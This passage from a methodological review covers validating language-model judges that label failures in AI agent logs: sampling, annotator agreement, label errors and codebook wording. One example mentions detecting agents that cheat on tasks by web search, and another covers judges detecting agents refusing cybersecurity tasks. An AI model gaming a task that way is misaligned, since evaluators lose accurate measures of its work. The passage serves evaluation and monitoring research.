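The fullest current guidance comes from Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, a joint paper by the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI, the evaluation group METR and others. Together with the points above, it suggests this order of work:

1. Draw a random sample from the runs that the judge will have to read. If some outcomes or categories are rare, draw at random within groups and take more from the rare ones.
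2. Have people label the sample without seeing the judge's output or knowing what result the researcher expects. One careful annotator is enough for a plain fact, such as whether a tool call succeeded. Questions of judgment need several.
3. Divide the labelled runs into a development part, for improving the prompt, and a test part that nobody looks at until the end. Keep all runs of the same task in the same part.
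4. Freeze the prompt, the codebook, the model version and any program that shortens the trajectories. Then run the judge on the test part.
5. Report recall and precision for each category, with intervals and the number of real cases. For steps, give the accuracy of the best positional rule as well.
6. Repeat the test with fresh labels when the judge model or the agent changes.

Sampling separately within groups of runs makes it practical to label enough rare cases, but the scores then need weights. Suppose a judge flags 100 runs out of 1,000, and people label 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs. They find 40 real errors in the first group and 2 in the second. The raw counts give a recall of 40 out of 42, or 95%. But each flagged run in the sample represents 2 runs and each unflagged one represents 18, so the estimate should be 80 errors found and 36 missed, a recall of 69%. This estimate is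 rough because it depends heavily on the two missed errors. Recall can't be estimated if the sample has no unflagged runs.

Dubois and colleagues list the right size for a validation set as an open question. For a single category, the number of real cases sets the limit. If 1.5% of runs fall in the category, collecting 20 cases by simple random sampling takes about 1,300 labelled runs. Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader search first and then having people review the results. To find cheating by web search, for example, the first step could be a search for any use of the internet. This takes less labelling, but it can't reveal cases that the broad search misses.

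Their example shows why the test part should stay untouched. They built a judge to detect when agents refuse cybersecurity tasks, and the researcher labelled the validation runs directly. On 400 samples, the judge reached an F1 of 0.998 for whether a refusal occurred. While reviewing the results, they noticed agents abandoning tasks as unsolvable, so they widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include this and compared the judge with the validation set again. The revision was reasonable, but the second comparison was not an independent test because the same runs had prompted the change.

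They use Inspect Scout, an open-source library for analysing agent logs. According to Meridian Labs' *Validation* page in the Scout documentation, the user writes a file that pairs each trajectory's identifier with the expected answer, usually one file per question put to the judge. The file can also have one column per category, and Scout treats a category that the judge doesn't mention as a no. During a scan, Scout displays the percentage of answers that match. This is plain accuracy, so for a category that occurs in 1.5% of runs, a judge that returned nothing would score 98.5%. Meridian Labs describe the labelled set as a "rough heuristic" for the effect of prompt changes, which makes it a development set in the terms used here. A final test needs other runs and the measures for rare categories.

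Dubois and colleagues advise revalidating the whole set-up whenever the judge model changes, because models respond differently to the same prompt. A change in the models that produce the runs can matter as much. Dubois and colleagues found that different generations of models refuse in different words, so a search for fixed phrases missed clear refusals. *Structural Baselines Matter* tested a detector that measured text similarity, not a language-model judge. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.55, close to guessing, when the researchers replaced the model that played the customer and left the agent's settings unchanged.

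## How reliable are the human labels?

Every score for a judge is calculated as if the human label were correct. But annotators read long technical logs, often have to guess what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and make mistakes. Researchers usually check the labels by measuring how often two annotators working separately agree. Annotators can share a mistake, so high agreement doesn't prove the labels right. If they often disagree, either many labels are wrong or the question has several good answers.

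### How annotators labelled the main datasets

For Who&When, three experts labeled the failed runs in three rounds. They marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain and settled them by discussion. Readers can't tell from a consensus label whether it was obvious or heavily debated.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) gives an idea of how much annotators disagree before they discuss their labels. Three annotators with experience of debugging multi-agent systems labelled 220 failed runs for a dataset called TraceElephant. Working alone, each named the agent at fault and the decisive step, and noted whether they were confident. They then discussed the uncertain runs until all agreed, and finally checked part of each other's work. Before any discussion, Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle several annotators and missing labels, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.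 Agreement afterwards was unanimous because the procedure required it. The researchers write that they divided the runs evenly among the annotators, but they don't explain how many runs more than one person labelled, so it is unclear how many runs the two figures are based on. Some mistakes could also remain in the labels annotators were confident about, because those runs were not discussed and a second person reviewed them only if they were in the part checked at the end.

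The MAST annotators had a different question: which of 14 failure categories occur in a run, with no step to name. Six experts had read 150 runs to draft the categories. Three annotators then labelled the same five runs from that collection, discussed their disagreements, and rewrote, merged or removed categories. They did this three times, and Cemri and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.88 for the final rounds. A further round on two systems outside the original collection, with the finished codebook, gave 0.79. (The paper's introduction attaches the 0.79 to the judge, but the detailed account describes it as agreement between people.)

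For TRAIL, four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging labelled each run span by span, and machine-learning researchers verified the labels. Deshpande and colleagues measured agreement on 63 runs. Reviewers changed 62 spans in total, 5.63% of the 444 in coding runs and 5.31% of the 697 in web-research runs. These are revision rates and can't be compared with a kappa, though the team take them as high agreement. The reviewers were checking existing labels, and most spans contain no error, so most decisions were probably easy. If errors were as common in the reviewed spans as in the whole dataset, about 330 of those spans would contain one, and the 62 changes equal almost a fifth of that number. This is only a rough guide, because the reviewed web-research runs averaged 21 spans and those in the whole dataset average 8.

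The TRAIL annotators also didn't check claims against the web or any other source outside the log, since the judges under test couldn't either. If an agent stated something false that the log did not contradict, the annotators could have labeled the span error-free.

### What makes a question easy to agree on

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Hu, Shukla and Huang) reports a kappa of 0.929 between people who decided whether a coding agent had failed through its own fault or because of a defect in the task, such as an ambiguous specification or a test that fails at random. Another version of the abstract gives a kappa above 0.84 for 158 cases from two benchmarks, so 0.929 may be the better of two results. Both figures are high because there are few possible answers and often hard evidence. For example, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a task that asked for the battery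 percentage of a virtual machine whose power-supply folder was empty, so anyone who opens the folder can see that no agent could have succeeded.

The labels in *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) are near the other end. In that paper, two language models solve a puzzle together, such as a maze, and each sees only part of it. Four experts read 100 of these runs without knowing the models, the scores or the judge's labels, and answered four yes-or-no questions about each. The paper measures agreement among the experts with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people.

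| Dimension | Question | Agreement among experts | Judge against expert majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Can every claim be traced to information an agent had? | 0.398 | 0.707 |
| Queried | Did either agent ask the other for a specific fact? | 0.650 | 0.668 |
| Integrated | Did a message combine both views before the decisive claim? | 0.694 | 0.725 |
| Re-derived | Did the receiving agent redo the work before the conversation ended? | 0.567 | 0.508 |

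An expert needs only one clear example to answer yes to the second question. To answer the first, an expert has to check every value in a long transcript, because a single invented value changes the answer. In one run, an agent listed walls that did not exist because it had swapped the rows and columns of its own map. An expert who doesn't redraw the map will probably miss this error. Sun and colleagues call the first question "threshold-sensitive" because experts differ on how small an unsupported detail can be and still count.

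Similarly, a third of TRAIL's revisions in the coding runs concerned "Resource Abuse", which covers repeated tool calls. Two annotators can see the same five calls and disagree about whether five is too many.

Diagnosing what went wrong also tends to be harder than judging the outcome. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewers reached substantial agreement on whether a benchmark's verdict was wrong but only moderate agreement on the diagnosis. The researchers conclude that detailed labels need explicit rules and practice. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares automatic verifiers with human labels and finds lower agreement on the agent's process than on the outcome in all three settings tested. The researchers attribute this to process being more subjective to judge.

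Finer categories lower agreement too. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), three annotators labelled each of 200 failed debates between models. Their Jaccard agreement (the labels two people share, divided by all the labels either gave) was 0.82 for six broad categories and 0.73 for the finer ones. Jaccard agreement does not correct for chance agreement, which is high here because 94.9% of the failed debates contain a failure to recover from an error and 83.4% contain faulty consensus.

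Annotators sometimes agree more on an error's step than on its category. On runs from τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, the three annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 for the decisive step, but only fair agreement on whether the error conflicted with the task, the earlier history or something in the same step.

Precise rules probably help annotators agree on which step contains the error. The guideline in *TrajAudit* (2026) counts a step as an error only when the agent has settled on a flawed direction, not while it is still weighing several hypotheses. When bad evidence first appears in a tool's output, the rule in *SearchAuditor* (2026) is to mark the step that made the call if the call was wrong, and otherwise the first decision that misread or misused the result. In and colleagues recruited experts who had passed interviews and trial annotations but deliberately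 gave them no guidance on the correct strategy, and these experts often marked different steps.

### Why published agreement is often too high

By the last MAST round, the annotators had discussed ten runs together and rewritten the definitions to resolve their disputes, so they presumably shared some understanding that the codebook didn't record. They were also labelling runs from the collection that had produced the categories. The 0.79 agreement on new systems is therefore a better guide to how well the codebook works on other systems, but if the same three people did that labelling, it doesn't show how consistently newcomers would apply the codebook. To test that, researchers would have to give the finished codebook to people who had no part in writing it and compute their agreement before they talk to each other.

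The samples are also small. With 14 categories, a round of five runs gives 70 yes-or-no answers per annotator. If about 16% of the answers are yes, as in the judge's test set, a kappa of 0.88 means two annotators differed on about two of the 70. One more disagreement would lower kappa by about 0.05. Only six of the 21 runs with human labels are from the two new systems. Later projects use somewhat larger samples. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents that carry out research projects, measured agreement on 50 of its 800 runs.

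Some projects discard the runs on which people disagree. For *VeriLA* (2025), crowd workers judged whether an agent had failed at 1,975 small parts of school mathematics problems, with three people labelling each part. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.41. The researchers kept the 973 parts with a unanimous label as training data. This makes the labels cleaner, but the remaining cases are probably the easy ones, and a judge tested only on such cases would look better than it is. TELBench has a milder form of the same problem. Wang, Feng and colleagues kept 1,000 of the 1,890 runs with at least one error, requiring clear error boundaries and evidence within the run. A score on TELBench therefore applies to fairly unambiguous errors.

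### When a model proposes the labels

Reading every step of a run is slow, so many teams have language models suggest errors first. For TELBench, two models from different companies each proposed error spans and gave reasons for them. Two experts from a pool of seven checked these proposals against the run and could reject, edit or add to them. The annotation screen highlighted the proposed spans in red and filled in the models' reasons in advance.

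The models' suggestions can bias the experts' labels towards what the models notice, an effect called anchoring. An expert may accept a plausible error that they would not have marked alone, or read the spans without highlights less carefully and miss an error there. Wang, Feng and colleagues told the models to suggest errors generously, which reduces the risk of missed errors but produces more suggestions that are plausible and wrong. Anchoring would also make the labels look more reliable, because two experts influenced by the same suggestion tend to agree with each other, and it would favour judges that resemble the models that made the suggestions.

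It is hard to say how much model suggestions influence human labels for agent runs. A direct test would have some experts label with suggestions and others without, on the same runs, and none of these projects reports one. The nearest evidence is from *TRAJDEBUG*, which compared several models' suggestions with the final majority labels. The match varied a lot between models and between parts of the dataset, and no single model consistently determined the result, so the annotators did not simply copy the suggestions. They could still have rejected the obviously wrong suggestions and accepted the subtly wrong ones, and the comparison can't reveal errors that both the models and the annotators missed.

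*OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) translates agent tasks into many languages and uses an automatic procedure to attribute each failure to the translation, the scoring or the agent. Native or fluent speakers reviewed a sample and confirmed 128 of 140 attributions (91.4%), excluding nine cases that they could not decide. They did not see the full trajectory, and their evidence sometimes included a model judge's reasoning, which may have swayed them. But for Japanese they confirmed only 68%, because they traced several supposed agent failures to bad translations. People seem able to overrule a model when they have knowledge that it lacks, but an expert who reads a 100-step log without that advantage may find it harder.

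The number of people who check each label also matters. In *SearchAuditor*, a model proposes error regions and a single annotator per run confirms or corrects them, so nobody can measure agreement between annotators, and only one person can catch a bad suggestion. *BenchTrace* (2026) uses two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and has human experts resolve their conflicts. The models often disagreed on the failure category, with kappa ranging from 0.23 to 0.64 across six tasks. But when both models give the same wrong category, there is no conflict for an expert to resolve.

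The categories themselves can also anchor annotators. To limit this, Pitre and colleagues had annotators describe what had gone wrong in their own words before seeing the codebook. Of the errors they described, 93.4% fitted one of its fine-grained categories. The same order would work for model suggestions. Experts would first label a random sample of runs unaided, and the team would then count how many of the errors they found were missing from the suggestions.

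### How wrong labels limit a judge's score

Suppose an annotator names the right step in 85 of 100 runs. A judge that is right every time will match only those 85 labels, so its measured accuracy is 85%. For a judge that makes mistakes, let a be its true accuracy, q the accuracy of the labels, and m the chance that the judge and the annotator pick the same wrong step when both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent:

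measured accuracy = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q) × m

A majority vote improves the labels. If three annotators are each right on 85% of runs and make independent mistakes, at least two of them are right on 94%. With m = 0.1, the formula gives:

| True accuracy of the judge | Measured against one annotator | Measured against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 94% |
| 80% | 68% | 75% |
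| 70% | 60% | 66% |

Wrong labels also shrink the measured gap between two judges. With one annotator, the gap here falls from ten points to eight, which makes a real difference harder to detect in a small test.

The accuracy of the human labels, not the rate at which annotators agree, limits how closely a judge can match them. Two annotators who are each right on 85% of runs would name the same step in only about 72%, but a perfect judge would match either of them 85% of the time. This helps explain why the judge in *The Collaboration Tax* reached a kappa of 0.707 against the expert majority on the grounded dimension, while the experts reached only 0.398 among themselves. Sun and colleagues suggest that the vote averages out differences in individual thresholds. The result doesn't show that the judge is better than an expert, because that would require also comparing each expert with a majority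 of the others.

In practice, the judge's and annotators' mistakes are not independent, because some runs are hard for everyone. If both tend to make the same mistakes, the judge can score above 85% without being right more often. Anchored labels make this more likely. Researchers could in principle measure annotators' accuracy directly on runs with a deliberately inserted error, such as those in *Who&When Pro*, though inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

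Label errors distort a judge's measured scores most when the category is rare. Suppose a category occurs in 15 of 1,000 runs, and the annotators miss 3 of those and wrongly mark 10 other runs, an error rate of about 1%. A perfect judge flags all 15 real cases, but only 12 match a label, so its measured precision is 80%. The annotators marked 22 runs in total, so its measured recall is 12 out of 22, or 55%. When a judge scores this low on a rare category, the labels for that category should be reread before the judge is blamed.

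### When the judge is right and the label is wrong

Some human labels are clearly wrong when someone checks them. Wang, Wen and colleagues found Who&When labels that blame an agent for runs cut short by a content filter. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes a mistake in AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent runs with human verdicts. The agent had to open the item whose image was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot, and the annotators marked the run as a success. An expert reviewed 30 of the runs that people had marked as successes and disagreed with 8 of the verdicts (27%, Wilson interval 14% to 44%). This does not give the error rate for the whole dataset, because the expert did not review a matching sample of failures.

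If reviewers look for label errors only in the runs where the judge and the label differ, their corrections can raise the judge's score but never lower it, because they miss the runs where both are wrong. Suppose a judge matches 70 of 100 labels, and a review of the other 30 finds that the judge was right on 10. Its accuracy appears to be 80%. But if the judge and the annotator were both wrong on 5 of the 70 matching runs, its true accuracy is 75%.

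A fairer review mixes all the disagreements with a random sample of the agreements and gives them to someone who did not write the original labels. This reviewer should form an answer from the trajectory before seeing the original label and the judge's label, and should not be told which is which. The counts then need weights, as in any test set sampled by groups, because the review includes every disagreement but only some of the agreements.

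If the annotator misread the log, the team can correct the label, rescore every judge on the corrected set and publish the old scores beside the new ones. If the codebook allowed both answers, the label wasn't really a mistake. In that case, the team should clarify the definition and relabel every run it affects, including those where the judge and annotator agreed, or else accept both answers for the disputed run.

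## How should failure categories be written so that a judge applies them consistently?

A judge can only choose among the categories in its codebook. If a kind of failure has no category, the judge has to misclassify it or leave it out. If two categories fit the same error, the judge may choose differently each time it sees that error. Anyone writing a codebook therefore has to find out which failures occur and then define them so that different readers, human or model, classify them the same way.

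### Categories from reading runs

The MAST and AgentRx teams both used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers build a list of categories from their material instead of starting with one. The first step is open coding, in which a reader goes through a run and describes each failure in a few words. The AgentRx annotators recorded the step, a short description that stayed close to the log, and their reason for calling it a failure. For the T-shirt run, the description might be "says 11 shirts are available, but the flags in the tool's output give another number".

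In the next step, called constant comparison, the annotators check each new description against those they already have. They reuse an old one if it matches and otherwise add a new one with a short definition. Suppose another agent retrieves the right order but adds up the prices wrongly. Both agents drew a wrong conclusion from the right data, so the annotators can merge the two descriptions into one category. They stop at saturation, when further runs no longer produce new kinds of failure.

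At that point, Barke and colleagues froze their nine categories, labelled the remaining runs, and relabelled the runs they had already read. Relabelling matters because annotators' standards can shift while the categories are still changing, and the first runs would otherwise keep labels based on an early draft.

Cemri and colleagues used a similar method with 150 runs by five systems that solved programming or mathematics problems. After the rounds of labelling and rewriting described earlier, their codebook had 14 categories in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the work.

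Reaching saturation does not make a list complete. If a failure occurs in a share p of runs, the chance that it never appears in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, the chance of missing it in 150 runs is 22%. Pitre and colleagues measured the effect on 3,211 failed debates between models, which they had already labelled. They drew random samples and counted how many of their categories turned up:

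| Debates sampled | Narrow categories that appear (of 26) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |

All six broad categories appeared within 50 debates. These figures overstate how much a small sample reveals, because the categories already existed and each only had to appear once. Annotators building a list may need several cases to recognise a pattern.

A category that is rare in one system can be common in another. Misreading a tool's output or other evidence is one of the rarest categories in these debates (14 of 3,211), but Barke and colleagues found it to be the root cause in 24% of the failed retail runs. Safety policies and access restrictions caused 9 of the 44 Magentic-One failures and none of the other 71 failures in the AgentRx collection. A codebook based on the retail runs alone would probably have no category for policy and access failures.

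Human readers also have limited time. The six MAST experts each spent over 20 hours on the 150 runs, which averaged more than 15,000 lines. Even if only one expert read each run, they had about 48 minutes per run, which means reading roughly five lines a second. They can't have read every line closely, so they probably noticed conspicuous patterns, such as repeated steps, more reliably than a wrong digit in a tool's output. Cemri and colleagues also chose to focus on failures that better system design could reduce, so their codebook is more useful for redesigning a team of agents than for testing a single agent's basic skills, such as counting.

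### Categories from models

After people had decided which spans were errors, Wang, Feng and colleagues used models for most of the work of writing TELBench's failure categories. Three models explained in free text why each error span was wrong, and the team reduced the explanations to 4,631 short reasons. They shuffled these, split them into 58 batches of about 80, and had a model condense each batch into ten types of error. Three rounds of merging turned the resulting 580 types into a draft list.

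People then edited the draft. They merged "unsupported claim" and "unverified submission", for example, into a single fault called Unsupported Commitment. They separated failing to check whether evidence exists from using a source that does not apply, because similar wording hid two different mistakes. They also wrote criteria for including and excluding cases, mapped the list back onto all the error spans, and looked for pairs of faults that were easy to confuse. The result was 18 faults in six families:

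| Family | Faults |
|---|---|
| Constraint handling | Misreading a constraint; omitting a check; relaxing a constraint; wrong answer format |
| Search and retrieval | Goal drift; wrong set of candidates; poor query |
| Evidence grounding | Unverified source; misused source; unsupported commitment |
| Entity mapping | Confused entities; attribute given to the wrong entity; memory or context error |
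| Information processing | Extraction error; calculation error; wrong aggregation or metric |
| Process control | Fixation on an early candidate; other process-control errors |

Models can process far more material than six experts, but this procedure can still lose rare faults. A fault that accounts for 30 of the 4,631 reasons would appear about once in every two batches, and a model condensing 80 reasons into ten types would probably merge it into a more common type. The team also told the models to end with 12 to 18 types, so the total of 18 depends as much on the level of detail the team chose as on the faults agents make.

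The models explained only spans that annotators had marked as errors, so an error that the annotators missed could not contribute a category. If the annotators had marked a correct span as an error, the models would probably still have given a plausible explanation, because the prompt presented the span as an error.

Pitre and colleagues combined the two approaches. They fixed six broad headings in advance and had models tag each failed debate with short descriptions. Tags that didn't fit any heading well stayed unassigned, and clusters of them could become new categories. The team also split any narrow category with more than 600 distinct tags. Common failures therefore get more detailed categories, but a rare category stays whole even if it contains two faults that need different fixes.

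A team can also merge existing codebooks. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, collected more than sixty named categories from 27 papers and grouped them into six clusters. They see the similar distinctions drawn by separate research teams as evidence for their clusters, but concede that another team might set the boundaries differently. Similar names can mislead. The paper matches MAST's verification failures, in which agents fail to check their own work, partly to a cluster about whether benchmarks measure ability correctly. These are different problems, so anyone who adds up counts from several codebooks has to compare the definitions first.

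### Ask for evidence that the judge can see

A definition is easier to apply if it says what must appear in the trajectory. The AgentRx checklist tries to do this by turning each category into three or four yes-or-no questions. For "Misinterpretation of Tool Output", the judge has to confirm that:

- the agent had received relevant output;
- it stated or implied a conclusion drawn from that output;
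- the conclusion contradicts the output, omits a crucial part of it, or contains a clear error of calculation or logic.

The T-shirt run passes all three tests, but it also passes the three tests for "Invention of New Information". A reader can point to the false claim ("11 available"), the number 11 is absent from the evidence, and the agent relied on it. The checklist has rules for separating technical faults. For example, an error counts as an invalid tool call only if it isn't mainly a network problem. But the checklist has no rule for separating these two categories.

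The invention category's definition also conflicts with one of its questions. The definition covers omitting relevant information, but the question is whether the claim is absent from all the available evidence. If an agent omits a fact that a tool returned, that fact is in the evidence, so a judge that takes the question literally would answer no and exclude the omission from the category.

The table below shows how a team might revise a vague category written on its first day, with the T-shirt run in mind.

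| | First draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Wrong information | Misinterpretation of tool output |
| Definition | The agent gives the user incorrect information | The agent misreads, miscounts or miscalculates from a tool's output, or ignores a part that changes the answer |
| Evidence | None required | Quote the output and the claim or action that conflicts with it, with step numbers |
| Clear case | None | The agent reports 11 available shirts, but the availability flags give another number |
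| Near miss | None | The agent reports 11 available shirts without looking up the product. Use "Invention of New Information" |
| Rule for overlap | None | Use this category if the agent had the output and a careless reading could have produced the claim; otherwise use invention |
| T-shirt run | Fits, but so would an invented number, or a number copied correctly from an outdated database | Fits at step 7, with the flags and "11 available" as evidence |

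Under the first draft, a developer who sees the label doesn't know whether to improve the agent's counting, make it look things up, or update the database. The revision separates these cases. Its rule for overlaps also gives the same label as the human annotators in the run where the FileSurfer saved a paper in one place and tried to open it in another. The path it tried ended in "path_to_july_2020_paper.pdf", which looks like a placeholder. Misreading the real path would not produce that name, so the error is an invention. The revised wording is only an illustration and would need testing.

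If a program has cut most of the tool's output from the trajectory, as in CocoaBench, a judge that is required to give a quotation may have nothing to quote, even when the category is right. The codebook then needs a "cannot tell" answer.

Some definitions depend on evidence outside the trajectory. Pitre and colleagues have a category for agents that notice a disagreement but fail to turn it into a correct final answer. A judge can't apply this without knowing the correct answer. For an experiment in which the judge did not see the outcome, they rewrote the category using only what a reader can check in the log. The new version requires a visible disagreement that nobody settles on its merits, so the debate either ends split or is decided by a vote, stated confidence, authority or one side's silence.

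Telling a judge the outcome may considerably change how often it reports a failure category. In their main comparison, Pitre and colleagues report premature consensus in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, but the prompt for failed debates presupposed a failure, while the prompt for successful debates hid the outcome. In the later experiment, one model labelled 152 pairs of debates without seeing the outcomes. Each pair had one correct and one incorrect debate on the same question. The model found premature consensus in 44% of the debates, divided almost evenly between correct and incorrect ones. The prompt may not explain the whole difference between the experiments, because the pairs were not a random sample and the later definition had stricter conditions. But telling the judge that a debate had failed may account for some of the apparent link between premature consensus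 and failure.

### Worked examples

In the best-known test of codebook wording, Cemri and colleagues added worked examples from their human-labelled runs to the MAST judge's prompt, and its kappa rose from 0.58 to 0.77. By the earlier reconstruction, missed categories fell from about 61 to 36 per 1,000 answers and false flags from about 47 to 24. The examples therefore did more than make the judge more likely to flag a category, which would have reduced misses but increased false flags.

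Examples may help because they convey habits that annotators share but haven't written down, such as how many repeated steps count as a fault. That helps a judge reproduce these annotators' labels, but it doesn't show that the definitions have become clearer. The test was also small, with at most 294 yes-or-no answers from 21 human-labelled runs, so the improvement in accuracy from 0.89 to 0.94 amounts to at most 15 answers. It used only o1 as the judge, and newer models may need the examples less or use them better.

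AgentRx (Barke et al.) provides a second, weaker test, in which synthetic examples were added, along with the checklist, to the prompt for the 29 retail runs. Category accuracy rose from 25.3% to 31.0%, while exact-step accuracy rose only from 32.2% to 33.3%. When the judge also had a list of rule violations, category accuracy was 37.9% without the examples and 46.0% with them. This pattern would be expected if examples clarify the categories without helping the judge find the error, but each gain in category accuracy amounts to only about two runs.

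Neither experiment tested which kind of example works best. Near misses should be especially useful, since typical cases rarely cause confusion. An example in which the agent invents a product nobody mentioned does not help the judge classify the T-shirt count. Two examples that differ in one respect, such as whether the agent had looked up the product before giving the number, show the judge where the boundary is. The examples also have to be consistent with each other and should not come from runs in the test set.

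### Checklists and the order of questions

Barke and colleagues also tested the checklist on its own. Their simplest judge already had a short definition of each category, so the comparison measures the effect of adding the yes-or-no questions. The table gives category accuracy first without the checklist, then with it. The GPT-5 results come from the first version of the paper, with 115 runs, and the others from a revised version with 170. RelWork is a collection of runs that the revision added.

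| Judge model | Retail | Flash | Magentic-One | RelWork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.3% → 25.3% | 53.9% → 57.9% | 36.4% → 37.1% | not in this version |
| o3 | 32.5% → 31.6% | 50.0% → 54.8% | 43.2% → 43.9% | 52.6% → 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 21.4% → 20.9% | 35.7% → 27.8% | 36.0% → 27.8% | 30.4% → 29.6% |

With the checklist, GPT-5 gained nothing on the retail runs and four percentage points on Flash, which is fewer than two of Flash's 42 runs. In the revised version, it again gained four points on Flash, from 58.7% to 62.7%, and lost about one on the retail runs, from 30.8% to 29.9%. The other models' results are no more encouraging, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with the checklist in all four collections.

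The nine categories have 29 questions in total, but extra questions help only if they separate the categories that a judge confuses. For the T-shirt run, they don't separate misinterpretation from invention. The judge's main difficulty may also have been one that no wording of the categories would fix, such as finding the right step or counting correctly.

The order in which the judge answers can make a bigger difference. In the revised version, Barke and colleagues compared a judge that names the step before the category with one that names the category first. On the retail runs, category accuracy was 32.5% with the step first and 41.9% with the category first. On Magentic-One, the step-first judge was more accurate, at 38.6% compared with 31.8%. They suggest that committing to a category early is especially harmful on long, nested trajectories. By default, their judge chooses both together.

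### One label or several

A codebook should distinguish a run that contains several errors from a single error that can fit several categories. In the T-shirt run, the missing authentication and the miscount are two errors, so a judge that lists every error should report both. The miscount seems to fit two categories, but reporting it under both would make it look like two errors.

AgentRx allows only one category per run, for the first unrecoverable failure. The category shares are easy to read because they add up to 100%, but the judge needs a rule for every overlap between categories. MAST asks about each category separately, so a run can have any number of them. This suits runs in which several things go wrong, but when two categories are hard to choose between, the judge can avoid the choice by answering yes to both. In one MAST example, a Phone Agent doesn't tell its Supervisor which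 username format to use, the Supervisor doesn't ask, and the login fails repeatedly. Cemri and colleagues label this as withholding information, although the Supervisor's failure to ask is just as visible in the log.

Allowing several labels per run can also hide categories that overlap too much. The codebook of Pitre and colleagues has at least four categories that could fit a group of agents that keeps changing its answer: "answer drift", "oscillating consensus", "correction drift or oscillation" and "unstable coordination". They intend the label to depend on the behaviour's role in the failure. For example, drift counts as a failure of recovery if the agents had a correct answer and lost it. That distinction makes sense, but a judge has to reconstruct how the debate went to apply it, and the words in the transcript may be identical in each case.

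Splitting a classification into two simpler questions sometimes helps. In TELBench, each error has one label for what the agent was doing, such as searching or verifying a source, and another for what went wrong. A poor query and a drift to the wrong candidates can both happen during search, so a single list that mixed activities with faults would force the judge to choose between two true descriptions.

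Some errors still fit more than one category. In one TELBench run, an agent had to identify a snooker match from clues about both players. It used the year the winner turned professional to satisfy a condition about the loser. Judging by the names of the faults, this could be either an attribute given to the wrong person or a misread constraint. If each error is assigned only one fault, the codebook needs a rule for which takes priority. One possible rule is to choose the misread constraint only if the agent restates the constraint wrongly, because a reader can check that in the log.

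### Broad parents, narrow children

Broad categories are easier to agree on but can be too broad to be useful. Nearly all the failed debates that Pitre and colleagues studied contain a failure to recover from an error, so a developer learns little from that label. Its narrower subcategories distinguish, for example, an ignored correction from a calculation that the agents tried and failed to repair. The two problems call for different changes.

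Narrow labels are hard for judges to apply. When Pitre and colleagues asked several models to label whole debates directly, the models could sometimes recover the broad categories but were weak and uneven on the narrow ones, particularly when they had to connect evidence across turns or decide whether a later reply had repaired an earlier mistake. The team's automatic procedure did much better, with an F1 of 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for narrow ones against human labels. It first condenses each debate into a card with the errors in each round and supporting evidence, then extracts short tags, and finally assigns categories.

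This suggests that narrow categories are workable if the judge collects evidence before it classifies. It doesn't show which part of the procedure is responsible, because the cards, the tags and the controlled assignment changed together.

A two-level codebook gives some protection against unreliable narrow categories. The judge chooses a broad parent and then a narrow child, and it can stop at the parent if the evidence doesn't support a child. The team can publish both levels if validation supports them, or only the parents if the children prove unreliable. This works best when the categories that judges confuse share a parent. For example, a judge that confuses misinterpretation with invention still gets the parent right if both sit under "wrong use of evidence", but gets both levels wrong if they have different parents.

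### "Other", "uncertain" and cases of doubt

Without an "other" option, a judge has to put every unfamiliar failure in a category that doesn't fit, which distorts the counts and hides the gap in the codebook. When the AgentRx judge chooses "Inconclusive", it has to propose its own name for the failure. A developer can then check the replies for recurring suggestions. Pitre and colleagues used unassigned tags in this way to expand their codebook.

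As with CocoaBench, a low rate of "other" labels is weak evidence that the categories are complete. The descriptions that Pitre and colleagues' annotators wrote before seeing the codebook are a better check. Of the errors in those descriptions, 98.1% fit one of the broad categories.

"Uncertain" covers cases in which the category exists but the judge can't tell whether it applies. Pitre and colleagues offered this option for three categories, and their model rarely used it. When they excluded the uncertain labels, they lost zero, one and five of the 304 debates, depending on the category. If many cases are uncertain, excluding them makes a judge look better than it is, so the number of exclusions should appear beside the score.

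The codebook should also include a rule for uncertain cases. CocoaBench tells its judge to include a category when unsure, which reduces misses but adds false flags. This is reasonable if a person will read every flagged run and can discard the mistakes, but riskier if a program counts the labels. The reconstructed rate for the MAST judge is 24 false flags per 1,000 answers, which means about one false label every three runs with a 14-category codebook. Doubling that rate would add another false label every three runs.

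The threshold for counting an error must be the same for every group in a comparison. Pitre and colleagues found communication errors in 34.6% of successful debates but only 18.4% of failed ones. They attribute the difference mainly to the prompt for successful debates, which covered any error with quoted evidence and so included minor issues that the other prompt left out. Without that explanation, a reader might conclude that poor communication helps agents succeed.

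### The revision loop

Good wording usually takes several attempts. The procedures used for MAST, AgentRx and TELBench suggest a loop with five stages:

1. Have people and the judge label the same runs independently, with reasons and quotations.
2. Compare the labels and count which pairs of categories they confuse.
3. Read the disagreements and classify them by cause.
4. Rewrite the definitions, examples or overlap rules responsible.
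5. Retest on runs that nobody used for the rewrite.

The third stage is easy to skip, but it determines what needs to change. Many disagreements have nothing to do with the wording:

| Cause | How it shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Different errors | The judge labels the missing authentication and the annotator the miscount | The rule for choosing the error |
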